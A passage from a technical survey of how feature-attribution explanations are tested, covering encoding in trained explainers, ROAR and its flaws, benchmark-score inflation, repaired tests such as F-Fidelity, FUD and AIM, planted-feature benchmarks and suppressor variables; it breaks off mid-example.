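The adversary does nothing to stop the explainer from omitting branching features. Let a, b and c be coin tosses, and let the model return a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Suppose the explainer may select only one feature and selects whichever toss the model returns. The approximator can infer c from the selection and is always right. The adversary receives c and the irrelevant toss, which give no information about the output. This selection achieves the maximum of AIL's objective, 1 bit, while always selecting a scores −0.31. If there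 is also a noise feature d and the explainer may select two features, selecting d with the relevant toss scores as well as selecting c with it.

Puli and colleagues prove that tests that retrain a network on the unselected features, such as ROAR, also give their best score to this selection, in a version of the example with some random errors. The mask in this example is independent of the output, the property that Liang and colleagues' Theorem 2 was meant to encourage. The explanation still encodes, because the mask adds information about the output when combined with the visible value. Independence between mask and output is therefore the wrong target, since the honest selection in the worked example has a mask that depends on the output and yet does not encode.

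Training against the adversary can even lead the explainer to leave out contrary evidence. Suppose a model calls a review positive when it has more positive words than negative ones, and a review has four positive words and two negative. If the explainer selects two positive words, two of each remain, and the adversary cannot easily predict the model's answer. If it selects one of each, three positive words and one negative remain, which suggest the model's answer. AIL therefore favours selecting only positive words, which would not show the reader that the review was mixed.

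Some of these failures would not show up in AIL's published scores. In the example with a, b and c, a retrained approximator would score 100 per cent on the selected features and 50 per cent, which is chance, on the unselected ones. The given model would give its original answer 75 per cent of the time when it received only the selected feature, but blanking could also cause such a drop.

A more direct test would train two networks on the given model's outputs, one with random masks and the other with the finished explainer's masks, and compare them on the explainer's selections. If both networks are accurate, their probabilities match when the explanation does not encode and differ when it does. The comparison has to use probabilities, not just the percentage of correct answers, because in the example both networks would always predict the right output, but the one trained on random masks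 would give it a probability of 0.75 and the other a probability of 1.

The network trained on random masks can also show when an explanation leaves out evidence against the model's answer. For each review, one can compare the probability this network gives that answer from the selected words with the probability the explained model gives it from the full text. If the first is much higher, the explanation has made the model look more certain than it was.

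## Masked inputs, inflated scores and repaired tests, 2019 to 2026

Removal tests run the given model on masked inputs, which are off-distribution. The output may therefore fall because a photograph with grey holes differs from the training data, rather than because masking removed information the model needs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. By this estimate, lost information accounts for about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and its unfamiliarity with the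 altered photographs accounts for the other 63.

### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a removal test needs a network trained on altered pictures. They called their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Compute an explanation for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. In both sets, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
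3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Low accuracy is good, because it means that the explanation found pixels the task depends on.

They first tried this with a linear model on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

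The main experiment covered 18 explanation methods and three sets of photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. The next table shows accuracies on ImageNet. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. The last column comes from a reversed version of the test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest.

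| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (low is good) | Only top 10% kept (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the removal test, three widely used methods do worse than a random ranking, and the two methods based on squares or variances do far better. This result made ROAR well known. The keep test ranks the methods in almost the opposite order, with Integrated Gradients well above random and VarGrad well below it. Hooker and colleagues set the keep test aside because it separated the methods less clearly.

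The two columns together show that Integrated Gradients places important pixels at both ends of its ranking. Removing the top 90 per cent leaves the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels, and a network trained on that tenth reaches 68.20 per cent. A network trained on the highest-scoring tenth reaches 70.38 per cent, and one trained on a random tenth reaches about 63.5. If the ranking were useless, networks trained on either end would do about as well as the one trained on random pixels.

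### Two objections to retraining

ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained model rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to the original network. Suppose the original model uses one of two thermometers in the same room, and an explanation correctly identifies that one. After its removal, a new model learns to use the other thermometer, so accuracy does not fall and the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in several stages and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant feature is removed. This can reveal a group of redundant features, but not which of them the original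 model used.

The new network can also learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out early that retraining supplies extra clues, such as the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation outlines a dog and ROAR blanks out those pixels, the retrained network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped hole. With L2X, a code in the mask made a selection look better than it was, but in ROAR it makes the selection look worse, because the test rewards low accuracy.

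The shape of the mask affects a retrained network's accuracy even when it reveals nothing about the class. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs in two ways, without using a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network was right 70.99 per cent of the time when they removed scattered random pixels, and 28.15 per cent of the time when they removed one random rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 61.95 and 5.33 per cent. Accuracy was higher with scattered pixels because enough neighbouring pixels remained to show what had been removed.

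An explanation can therefore beat the usual random control just because the pixels it highlights are clumped together. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture. This difference in shape may account for some of those two methods' large lead.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing heat-maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it cannot add any to the map, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a variant that fills removed pixels from their neighbours. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores are biased towards blurry maps. The rectangles are stronger evidence, because blurring might make a map's ranking more accurate by removing noise, even though it reduces the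 total information in the map.

### Why the lowest-scoring pixels matter

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, explain why both ends of the ranking are informative. Integrated Gradients gives a negative score to a pixel that counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image longest, even though they matter a great deal.

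Removal can even make these pixels more informative. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common animals, and stripes appear on every tiger, on half of the cats and on nothing else. In tiger pictures, the stripes get a high score, so ROAR removes them. In pictures of striped cats, the stripes count against "cat", so they get a negative score and stay. Before removal, a striped animal had a one in three chance of being a cat. After removal, any animal that still has stripes is certainly a cat, and the information that stripes carry about whether the animal is a cat rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

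Cai and colleagues state this increase as a theorem, but their proof uses an approximation and the increase does not always occur. The mechanism is real, but the size of its effect depends on the data. With three equally common animals, and stripes on every tiger but only a tenth of the cats, the same calculation gives a decrease from 0.13 to 0.05 bits.

Even a pixel that supports the right class can get a negative score. Classifiers usually turn the raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If a pixel raises the raw score for "cat" by 1 and the raw scores for all the other animals by 2, the probability of "cat" falls. A correct heat-map can therefore show parts of the cat as evidence against "cat".

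Their remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest, as in the reversed test that Hooker and colleagues had set aside. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning that starts from the given model's own weights. The fastest version freezes all but the network's final layer and uses a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth of the training time, which makes the test about a hundred times faster. The extended version of the paper (2025) reports accuracies for networks that received only a tenth of the pixels.

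| Pictures and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ROAR (low is good) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| Digits, keep and retrain (high is good) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| Digits, keep and tune the final layer (high is good) | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| STL10 photographs, ROAR (low is good) | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
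| STL10 photographs, keep and retrain (high is good) | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| STL10 photographs, keep and tune the final layer (high is good) | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

ROAR ranks Integrated Gradients last of the four on digits, while every keep test ranks it first. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of the keep tests, because they expect on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients is the best of the three methods. That argument is partly circular, since a test chosen for agreeing with the theory can't confirm it. But the explanation of the negative scores doesn't depend on that argument, and it also accounts for the clue in the 2018 ImageNet figures.

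The method expected to score best on the new test did not always do so. Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one from removing the least relevant pixels first and the other from removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. For Integrated Gradients the area was 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on Swin-T, a transformer network, hardly better than a random ranking. A version that averages over noisy paths scored about 30 on both. One explanation they offer is that interactions cancel along the straight path from the baseline. For the function (x1 − x2)² at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although changing either one alone changes the output.

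Keeping the selected features also brings back the original encoding problem, since a network trained on the selections can learn to decode them. Freezing most of the network makes it harder to learn a code, but the final layer can still associate the class with anything the frozen layers detect, including the pattern of gaps. It is unclear from the experiments how much this matters, because they cover only gradient-based explanations, which had not been trained to select features.

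### Scores that rise while the explanations stay the same

If a model's behaviour on masked text has no bearing on its normal use, someone can change that behaviour without affecting anything else. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used the ERASER datasets and modified models' behaviour on masked text to raise their test scores, without changing their predictions or explanations on ordinary text.

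The table gives comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the selected words are missing, for film reviews.

| Explanation | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words on a modified model scored higher than any real explanation of the original model. The models' F1 score on ordinary reviews was 92.4 throughout. Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average, because the original models were already confident when given only the selected words. Hsia and colleagues report identical figures for random words on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. The large increases for the other methods do not depend on those figures.

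The inflated scores are correct in one sense, because the modified model's confidence collapses when the selected words are missing. But this collapse is not evidence of how the model handles complete reviews.

The result matters most when the same party supplies both the model and the explanations, as a lender might for a regulator. It matters less when researchers compare several explanations of one unmodified model. Those comparisons still have a milder form of the problem, because ordinary training does not determine how a model responds to masked text, so its response may be arbitrary.

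Hsia and colleagues also inflated the scores of EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, this time by changing the explanations instead of the model. They took the model's prediction and selected words from the review that are typical of the predicted class, without examining how the model had reached its prediction. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7 per cent with ten of these words and 92.4 per cent with a hundred, compared with 92.5 per cent for the model itself. Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as undetected if its score was within 10 per cent of the model's, so both the ten-word and hundred-word explanations went undetected. Explanations of a single word scored only 61.5 per cent and were detected.

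This differs from L2X's trick, in which a pixel's position encoded a class. The selected words here are real evidence for the class, and EVAL-X correctly treats them as such. The explanation misleads because it omits any evidence against the class and depends on the model only through its answer. A high EVAL-X score therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful, although a very low score is still a warning sign.

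There is no particular reason to suspect this kind of inflation in explanations that nobody has tried to game, such as a gradient or an occlusion map. It is harder to rule out for trained explainers. REAL-X, for example, learns by maximising nearly the same quantity that EVAL-X measures, so its training can exploit the same weakness without anyone intending it.

### Comparing with random selections

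The simplest repair keeps the masking and adds a control. *ICE* (2026) applies the same intervention to the words that an explanation selects and to randomly chosen words, then compares the results. If deleting any ten words makes a text strange, the strangeness should affect both results equally and cancel out.

The new assumption is that random deletions are as strange as the deletions they are compared with. This assumption can fail badly for pictures. In Song and colleagues' test with rectangles, two random masks of the same size differed by 43 points at half coverage. A control for pictures would have to match the shape of the mask as well as its size. The random-deletion control tests the given model itself and trains no network on the masks, so no network can learn to decode them. But it offers little protection against deliberate changes to the model, because someone could make a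 model respond to the loss of the selected words and not of random ones.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random masks

A more thorough repair is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they resemble data it has already seen. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the given model on inputs with randomly masked features, then scores explanations with that copy. The fine-tuning does not depend on any explanation, so one copy can be used for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

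They also limit how much the test removes. Suppose an input has d features, of which the explanation selects s, and fine-tuning removed at most a share β of the input. The test removes a random share of the selected features, equal to

min(α, β·d / s),

where the user sets α. For a digit with 784 pixels, of which 400 are selected, setting α to 0.5 would mean removing 200 pixels. If β is 0.1, the limit is 78. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over random choices of the pixels to remove. A companion score does the same with the unselected features.

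To check the test, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they already knew. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into a heat-map from an established method, making six versions that ranged from intact to entirely random. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. In the next table, −1 means that a test put the versions in the right order over all mask sizes, and +1 means that it put them in the reverse order. The Grad-CAM method produces smooth, coarse heat-maps.

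| Pictures and original heat-map | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain removal and ROAR failed badly for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where both ranked noise above the real heat-map. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with ROAR ranking blurry maps too high, so ROAR's errors are not all in the same direction. F-Fidelity did best, but the column for partial random removal shows that most of the improvement came without any fine-tuning. For that column, Zheng and colleagues ran the original model and removed only a random part of the selected features.

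The need for a repair also varies. When the researchers removed the unselected features instead, all four tests ordered the versions correctly in these four settings. On the SST-2 film-review sentences, plain removal already ordered the versions perfectly. On boiler sensor data, when the researchers removed the unselected features, the correlation with the true order was 0.22 for plain removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where 1 is ideal.

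The design assumes that adding noise always makes an explanation worse, which is true only if the original was better than random. It also tests whether a score can detect noise in one kind of heat-map, which is easier than ranking two different methods.

Zheng and colleagues also prove how the score changes with k, the number of features selected. Suppose the features fall into groups whose members are equally important, and the model's accuracy depends only on how many features from each group are visible. If the ranking is correct, the score rises with k until the most important group is complete, and falls once k is large enough. The turning point can therefore suggest how many features an explanation should contain, but only roughly, because real features seldom fall into such neat groups.

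F-Fidelity replaces the assumption that the original model behaves sensibly on masked inputs with the assumption that the fine-tuned copy uses the same features as the original. The new assumption may be false when features are redundant, because fine-tuning trains the copy to use whichever features remain, and it can learn to rely on a feature that the original does not use. Because of the cap on masking, the test also never runs the model on the selected features alone, so it no longer measures sufficiency in the usual sense.

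Like EVAL-X, the copy trains on random masks, so it cannot learn a code contained in an explainer's choice of features. But it also fails, as EVAL-X does, to detect when a selection contains only evidence for the predicted answer.

Deploying the fine-tuned model is one way to avoid testing a copy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies masked fine-tuning to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and treats the result as the model to be explained. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. This solves the problem for people who train their own models, but not for an auditor who receives a finished one.

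### FUD: filling the gaps with a diffusion model

A test can also fill the gaps in a masked input to make it look ordinary. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces FUD, a test that reconstructs the masked regions of a picture with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures in many small steps, and it can also complete a picture around the parts that are already there. The model being explained then receives a complete, natural-looking picture. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's results differ significantly from those of earlier tests, and they consider FUD more reliable.

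FUD leaves the given model unchanged, which is an advantage over ROAR and F-Fidelity. It assumes that the diffusion model fills missing regions realistically, with the right variety of contents for the surroundings, instead of assuming that the given model can handle missing regions. If the diffusion model generates typical pictures too often, or was trained on a different kind of photograph, its errors become part of the score.

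A good reconstruction also makes the test measure what a region adds to the rest of the picture, which is very little if the region is redundant. If an explanation selects a dog's ear and the rest of the dog is visible, the diffusion model will probably paint another ear, so the output hardly changes even if the model being explained relied on the ear. Cai and colleagues raise the related objection that generative replacement in general takes away researchers' precise control over what they change, and that the replacement no longer matches the baseline that many attribution methods use to define their scores.

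Neither the given model nor the diffusion model trains on the explainer's masks, so neither can learn a code that links masks to answers. The reconstruction can still reveal the answer through ordinary visual cues. For example, if a dog-shaped hole is surrounded by a lead and a collar, the diffusion model may fill it with a dog.

Researchers have used natural replacements for text too. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a generator to rewrite the highlighted words in a language model's input, with the goal of changing the model's output while keeping the text fluent. The aim is the same as FUD's, but because these replacements are meant to change the output, they are less likely to restore what was removed.

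### AIM: replacement values from an attack

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, also leave the given model unchanged, but take the replacement values from an adversarial example, a copy of the input with small changes designed to make the model fail. Their method, adversarial information masking, shares only its abbreviation with Vo and colleagues' explainer. Hsieh, Fang and Wei's method works in four steps.

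1. Add a little random noise to the input.
2. Change every feature slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and repeat this ten times without moving any feature further than a limit ε from its original value.
3. Choose ε so that the model does no better than chance when all its features take the adversarial values.
4. Copy the adversarial values into the features under test, and leave the others as they were.

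One test masks the most relevant features first, then repeats the process with the least relevant first, and measures the gap between the two accuracy curves. It averages this gap over mask sizes up to half the input and divides the average by the accuracy lost when everything is masked. A random ranking should have a gap of zero.

The experiments covered pictures, sound recordings and electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers compared adversarial values with zeros and with values interpolated from neighbouring ones.

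| Input and explanation | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, random | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Pictures, Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| Spectrograms, random | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Spectrograms, gradient | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| Spectrograms, gradient without signs | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| EEG channels, random | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG channels, Integrated Gradients | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.500 |

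Adversarial values kept the random gap close to zero on all the data. By this check, they were better than zeros only on the EEG data, and zeros did just as well on pictures and spectrograms.

The differences between real explanations are much larger. The plain gradient has one of the two highest scores on spectrograms under interpolation but is no better than random under adversarial values. Integrated Gradients goes from 0.500 to 0.010 on EEG channels. Conclusions drawn from one column would therefore contradict those drawn from another.

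Much of this pattern follows from how the attack works. For a linear model with weights w, the attack moves feature i by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so replacing that feature lowers the score by ε·|wi|, whatever the sign of the weight. A ranking by signed gradient puts large positive weights at the top and large negative weights at the bottom. The attack does equal damage at both ends, so the gap is close to zero. Dropping the signs moves all the large weights to the top, and the gap widens. The preference for unsigned scores on spectrograms therefore comes partly from the test. The signed gradient did best, however, when the researchers masked EEG frequencies.

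In the worked example, f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, an attack with ε = 0.1 at the input (1, 1, 1) moves x1 and x2 to 0.9. Replacing x1 lowers the output by 0.3, replacing x2 lowers it by 0.1, and the unused x3 has no effect. These drops are a tenth of the gradient, (3, 1, 0). At (0, 1, 1), the attack moves x1 to −0.1 and lowers the output by 0.3, whereas replacing x1 with zero would change nothing. The method therefore avoids removal's familiar failure to detect features that are already zero, but for small ε it measures the model's local sensitivity rather than what the feature's presence contributed.

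The new assumption is that the features an attack can do the most harm by changing are the ones the model uses on ordinary inputs. This is open to doubt, since networks often fail on adversarial examples because of tiny patterns with no visible meaning. An input with some adversarial values is also off-distribution, even if it looks normal.

Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two masking orders rank the explanation methods alike. Adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. With zeros, the two rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine image settings. On ImageNet, interpolation gave better agreement than adversarial values for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61. The researchers note that a test can be consistently wrong, so agreement is only limited evidence that a test is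 good. They tested no language models or transformers.

No network trains on the masks here, so none can learn a code. Masking the unselected features can also expose an omission. If an explanation leaves out a branching feature, such as the café's temperature, attacking that feature can still change the given model's output.

### Two copies of a feature under each test

The earlier example, in which x1 and x2 both equal a coin toss y and x3 is noise, shows what these repairs lose. Suppose the given model uses only x1 and outputs 1 when it is above 0.5, so selecting x1 is correct and selecting x2 is wrong. The table gives the accuracy each test would measure after removing the selected feature, if every trained network learned perfectly. These figures are calculated from the example, not taken from the papers.

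| Test | x1 removed | x2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with zero | 50% | 100% |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% |
| F-Fidelity | 100% | 100% |
| FUD | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial values, ε just above 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

ROAR trains a new model that uses whichever of x1 and x2 is left. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a duplicate of the model to do the same. FUD's generator restores x1 from x2. None of these three methods can distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong one, but the cruder method of replacing features with zero can.

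As with AIL, the reason is that x1 and x2 never differ in the data. Only an off-distribution input such as (0, 1, 0) can distinguish a model that uses x1 from one that uses x2. Finding out which of two redundant features a model uses therefore requires running it on an input that would not normally occur, and its response there may not reflect its usual behaviour.

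## Tests with features known to be unimportant

Researchers rely less on off-distribution inputs when they know in advance which features matter. They build the data or the model so that some features should not matter, then check whether explanations leave those features out.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures of each combination, so the scene can't be predicted from the object. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent.

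| Network | Whole picture | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1 | 93.1 | 9.7 |
| Names the scene | 94.0 | 9.8 | 95.5 |

The object matters more to the first network than to the second. But the second network doesn't ignore the object entirely, since its accuracy rises slightly when the object is removed. Yang and Kim therefore use three comparisons instead of requiring the object to get a score of zero.

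- *Model contrast* is the object's average attribution in the object network minus its average attribution in the scene network. High is good.
- *Input dependence* is the share of pictures in which the scene network's explanation gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers. High is good, and a random choice of region gives about 50 per cent.
- *Input independence* uses a patch that looks like a dog but has been tuned to leave the network's outputs almost unchanged. It is the share of pictures in which adding the patch changes the attribution of that area by less than 10 per cent.

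Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the last two but showed little contrast between the networks, and Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog whether or not the network relied on it. In the patch test, most of the other methods gave the dog much more attribution in over 80 per cent of pictures.

The patch test may be too strict. The patch as a whole has almost no effect, but its pixels may have large effects that cancel, as in the earlier model x1 + x2 − x3. Yang and Kim discard negative scores, so a correct explanation of such a patch would count as a false alarm.

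They also trained ten networks to classify scenes. Every bamboo forest had a dog in it, and the dog also appeared in none, some or all of the other nine kinds of scene, depending on the network. They expected the dog to matter less as it became more common. Removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when the dog appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance therefore dropped mostly in one step rather than gradually, so the test can show whether an explanation distinguishes a useful dog from a useless one, but it shows little about finer differences in importance.

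### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

A planted clue doesn't test an explanation if the model can ignore it. For example, a network that can already recognise a bamboo forest can classify the picture without using a dog planted in it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevent this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by making the rest of the picture useless for prediction.

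1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by a coin toss.
2. Alter part of every photograph whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or changing its brightness.
3. Train a network on the new labels. Without the alteration, it can't expect to be right more than half the time, so high accuracy on new pictures proves that it has learned to detect the alteration.
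4. Measure the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the altered area. For unaltered pictures, use the area where the alteration would have been, because its absence is also a clue.

They trained 100 networks, of which 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate, and expected nearly all the attribution to fall in the altered area. None of the five explanation methods they tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in areas that covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random heat-map would place 40 per cent there. SHAP's success depended heavily on the kind of alteration. Explanations also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for a negative answer.

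For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The classifier was over 97 per cent accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3 per cent. This failure may be specific to the network's design. The network computes attention after a layer that mixes each word with its neighbours, so a neighbouring word can carry the information about an article.

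Trained selectors of the kind used in rationalization did much better in the same test, and all but one selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made a harder version in which only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The selectors still picked almost only articles, but the one trained by reinforcement learning often included uninformative articles and missed informative ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that both halves of the review had affected the answer.

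Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a known word as a shortcut, verify that the model uses it, and then check whether explanations rank it near the top. Verification matters because a model does not always learn a planted shortcut.

### Recent benchmarks and what they take as the truth

Benchmarks since 2025 differ mainly in how they decide which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial tables with 20 features, of which only the first five or six affect the label and most of the others are noise. The correct scores come from the formula that generated the labels, not from the network trained on them. The network classified about 92 per cent of test cases correctly on the simplest dataset and about 84 per cent on the one with interactions. It trained for 200 passes over 4,000 examples without dropout, a common safeguard against memorisation,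 so it may have learned to use some of the noise. If it did, an explanation that correctly showed this would receive a lower score. The benchmark scores only cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds that don't predict the class. The networks are about 99 per cent accurate, so they must be using the shapes. But a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, and the benchmark counts the whole shape as correct. High accuracy makes it safe to treat the background as mostly unimportant, but it doesn't show that every pixel of the shape is important. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, similarly records where it inserted a class-specific signal. Its documentation acknowledges the criticism that this record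 may not match what the model learned.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by using hand-built models with known formulas. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses a fully synthetic setting, which it compares to a laboratory for examining a method before using it elsewhere. A formula shows which features the model never uses, but it does not determine how to divide the credit among the others. *XAI-Units* calculates its correct scores relative to a baseline. In the worked example, f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the zero for x3 is undisputed, but the formula alone does not determine whether the correct scores are (3, 1, 0) or (2.5, 0.5, 0).

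*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) measures the true importance of features on the trained model. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made from separate parts. Because a program draws each bird, it can redraw the same bird without wings, leaving no grey patch where they were. The importance of the wings is the resulting drop in the model's output. The paper extends this method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

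This removes much of the off-distribution problem, but the ground truth it produces is effectively the occlusion attribution. In the worked example it would be (3, 1, 0), so the Shapley values would count as partly wrong. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), it would give both features zero. The framework is therefore better for checking whether a method credits unused features than for ranking methods that split interactions differently.

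### A feature that cancels noise

All these tests assume that the model should ignore a feature unrelated to the label. A suppressor variable breaks this assumption because it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from an example that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. The label z is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and η is noise that has nothing to do with the label. The model receives

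x1 = z + η and x2 = η.

The model f(x) = x1 − x2 recovers the label perfectly. If η is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, x1 alone gives the right label 84 per cent of the time, while x2 alone is no better than chance.

Suppose z is 1 and η is 3, so the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. The model is linear, so occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give (4, −3). The gradient is (1, −1), which predicts every change in the output exactly, so its INFD is zero. Changing the −1 to 0 would make the prediction wrong whenever x2 changes.

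An adversary like the one used in AIL would give the opposite result. If the explainer selects only x1, the adversary receives only x2 and can predict the output no better than chance. By that test x2 is unimportant, although setting it to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 84 per cent. So a network's failure to predict the output from the unselected features does not show that those features are unimportant to the given model.

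Wilming and colleagues extend the example to two noise terms with correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. The weights of the best possible classifier are then in the ratio

w2 / w1 = −c·s1 / s2.

With c = 0.9, s1 = 2 and s2 = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.25 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the feature with the largest weight would therefore select the suppressor, which is unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for many methods and find that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and removal tests all assign importance to the suppressor. The methods that assign it zero importance use the correlations in the data. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives (1, 0) in the simpler example.

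### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By this rule, every method that credits x2 is wrong. They worry that a pathologist reading a heat-map of a tissue image may look for familiar patterns and ignore less familiar ones, which could reinforce false beliefs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that an explanation may suggest changing a suppressor, which cannot change the outcome in the real world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit given to a suppressor as a false positive and proposes a way to reduce it in non-linear models.

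Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between the truth about how the data arise and the truth about what the model does, and use the second as their standard even when the model relies on misleading patterns. By that standard, an explanation that credits x2 is correct, because changing x2 changes the model's output.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which both sides have a point. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

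glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise.

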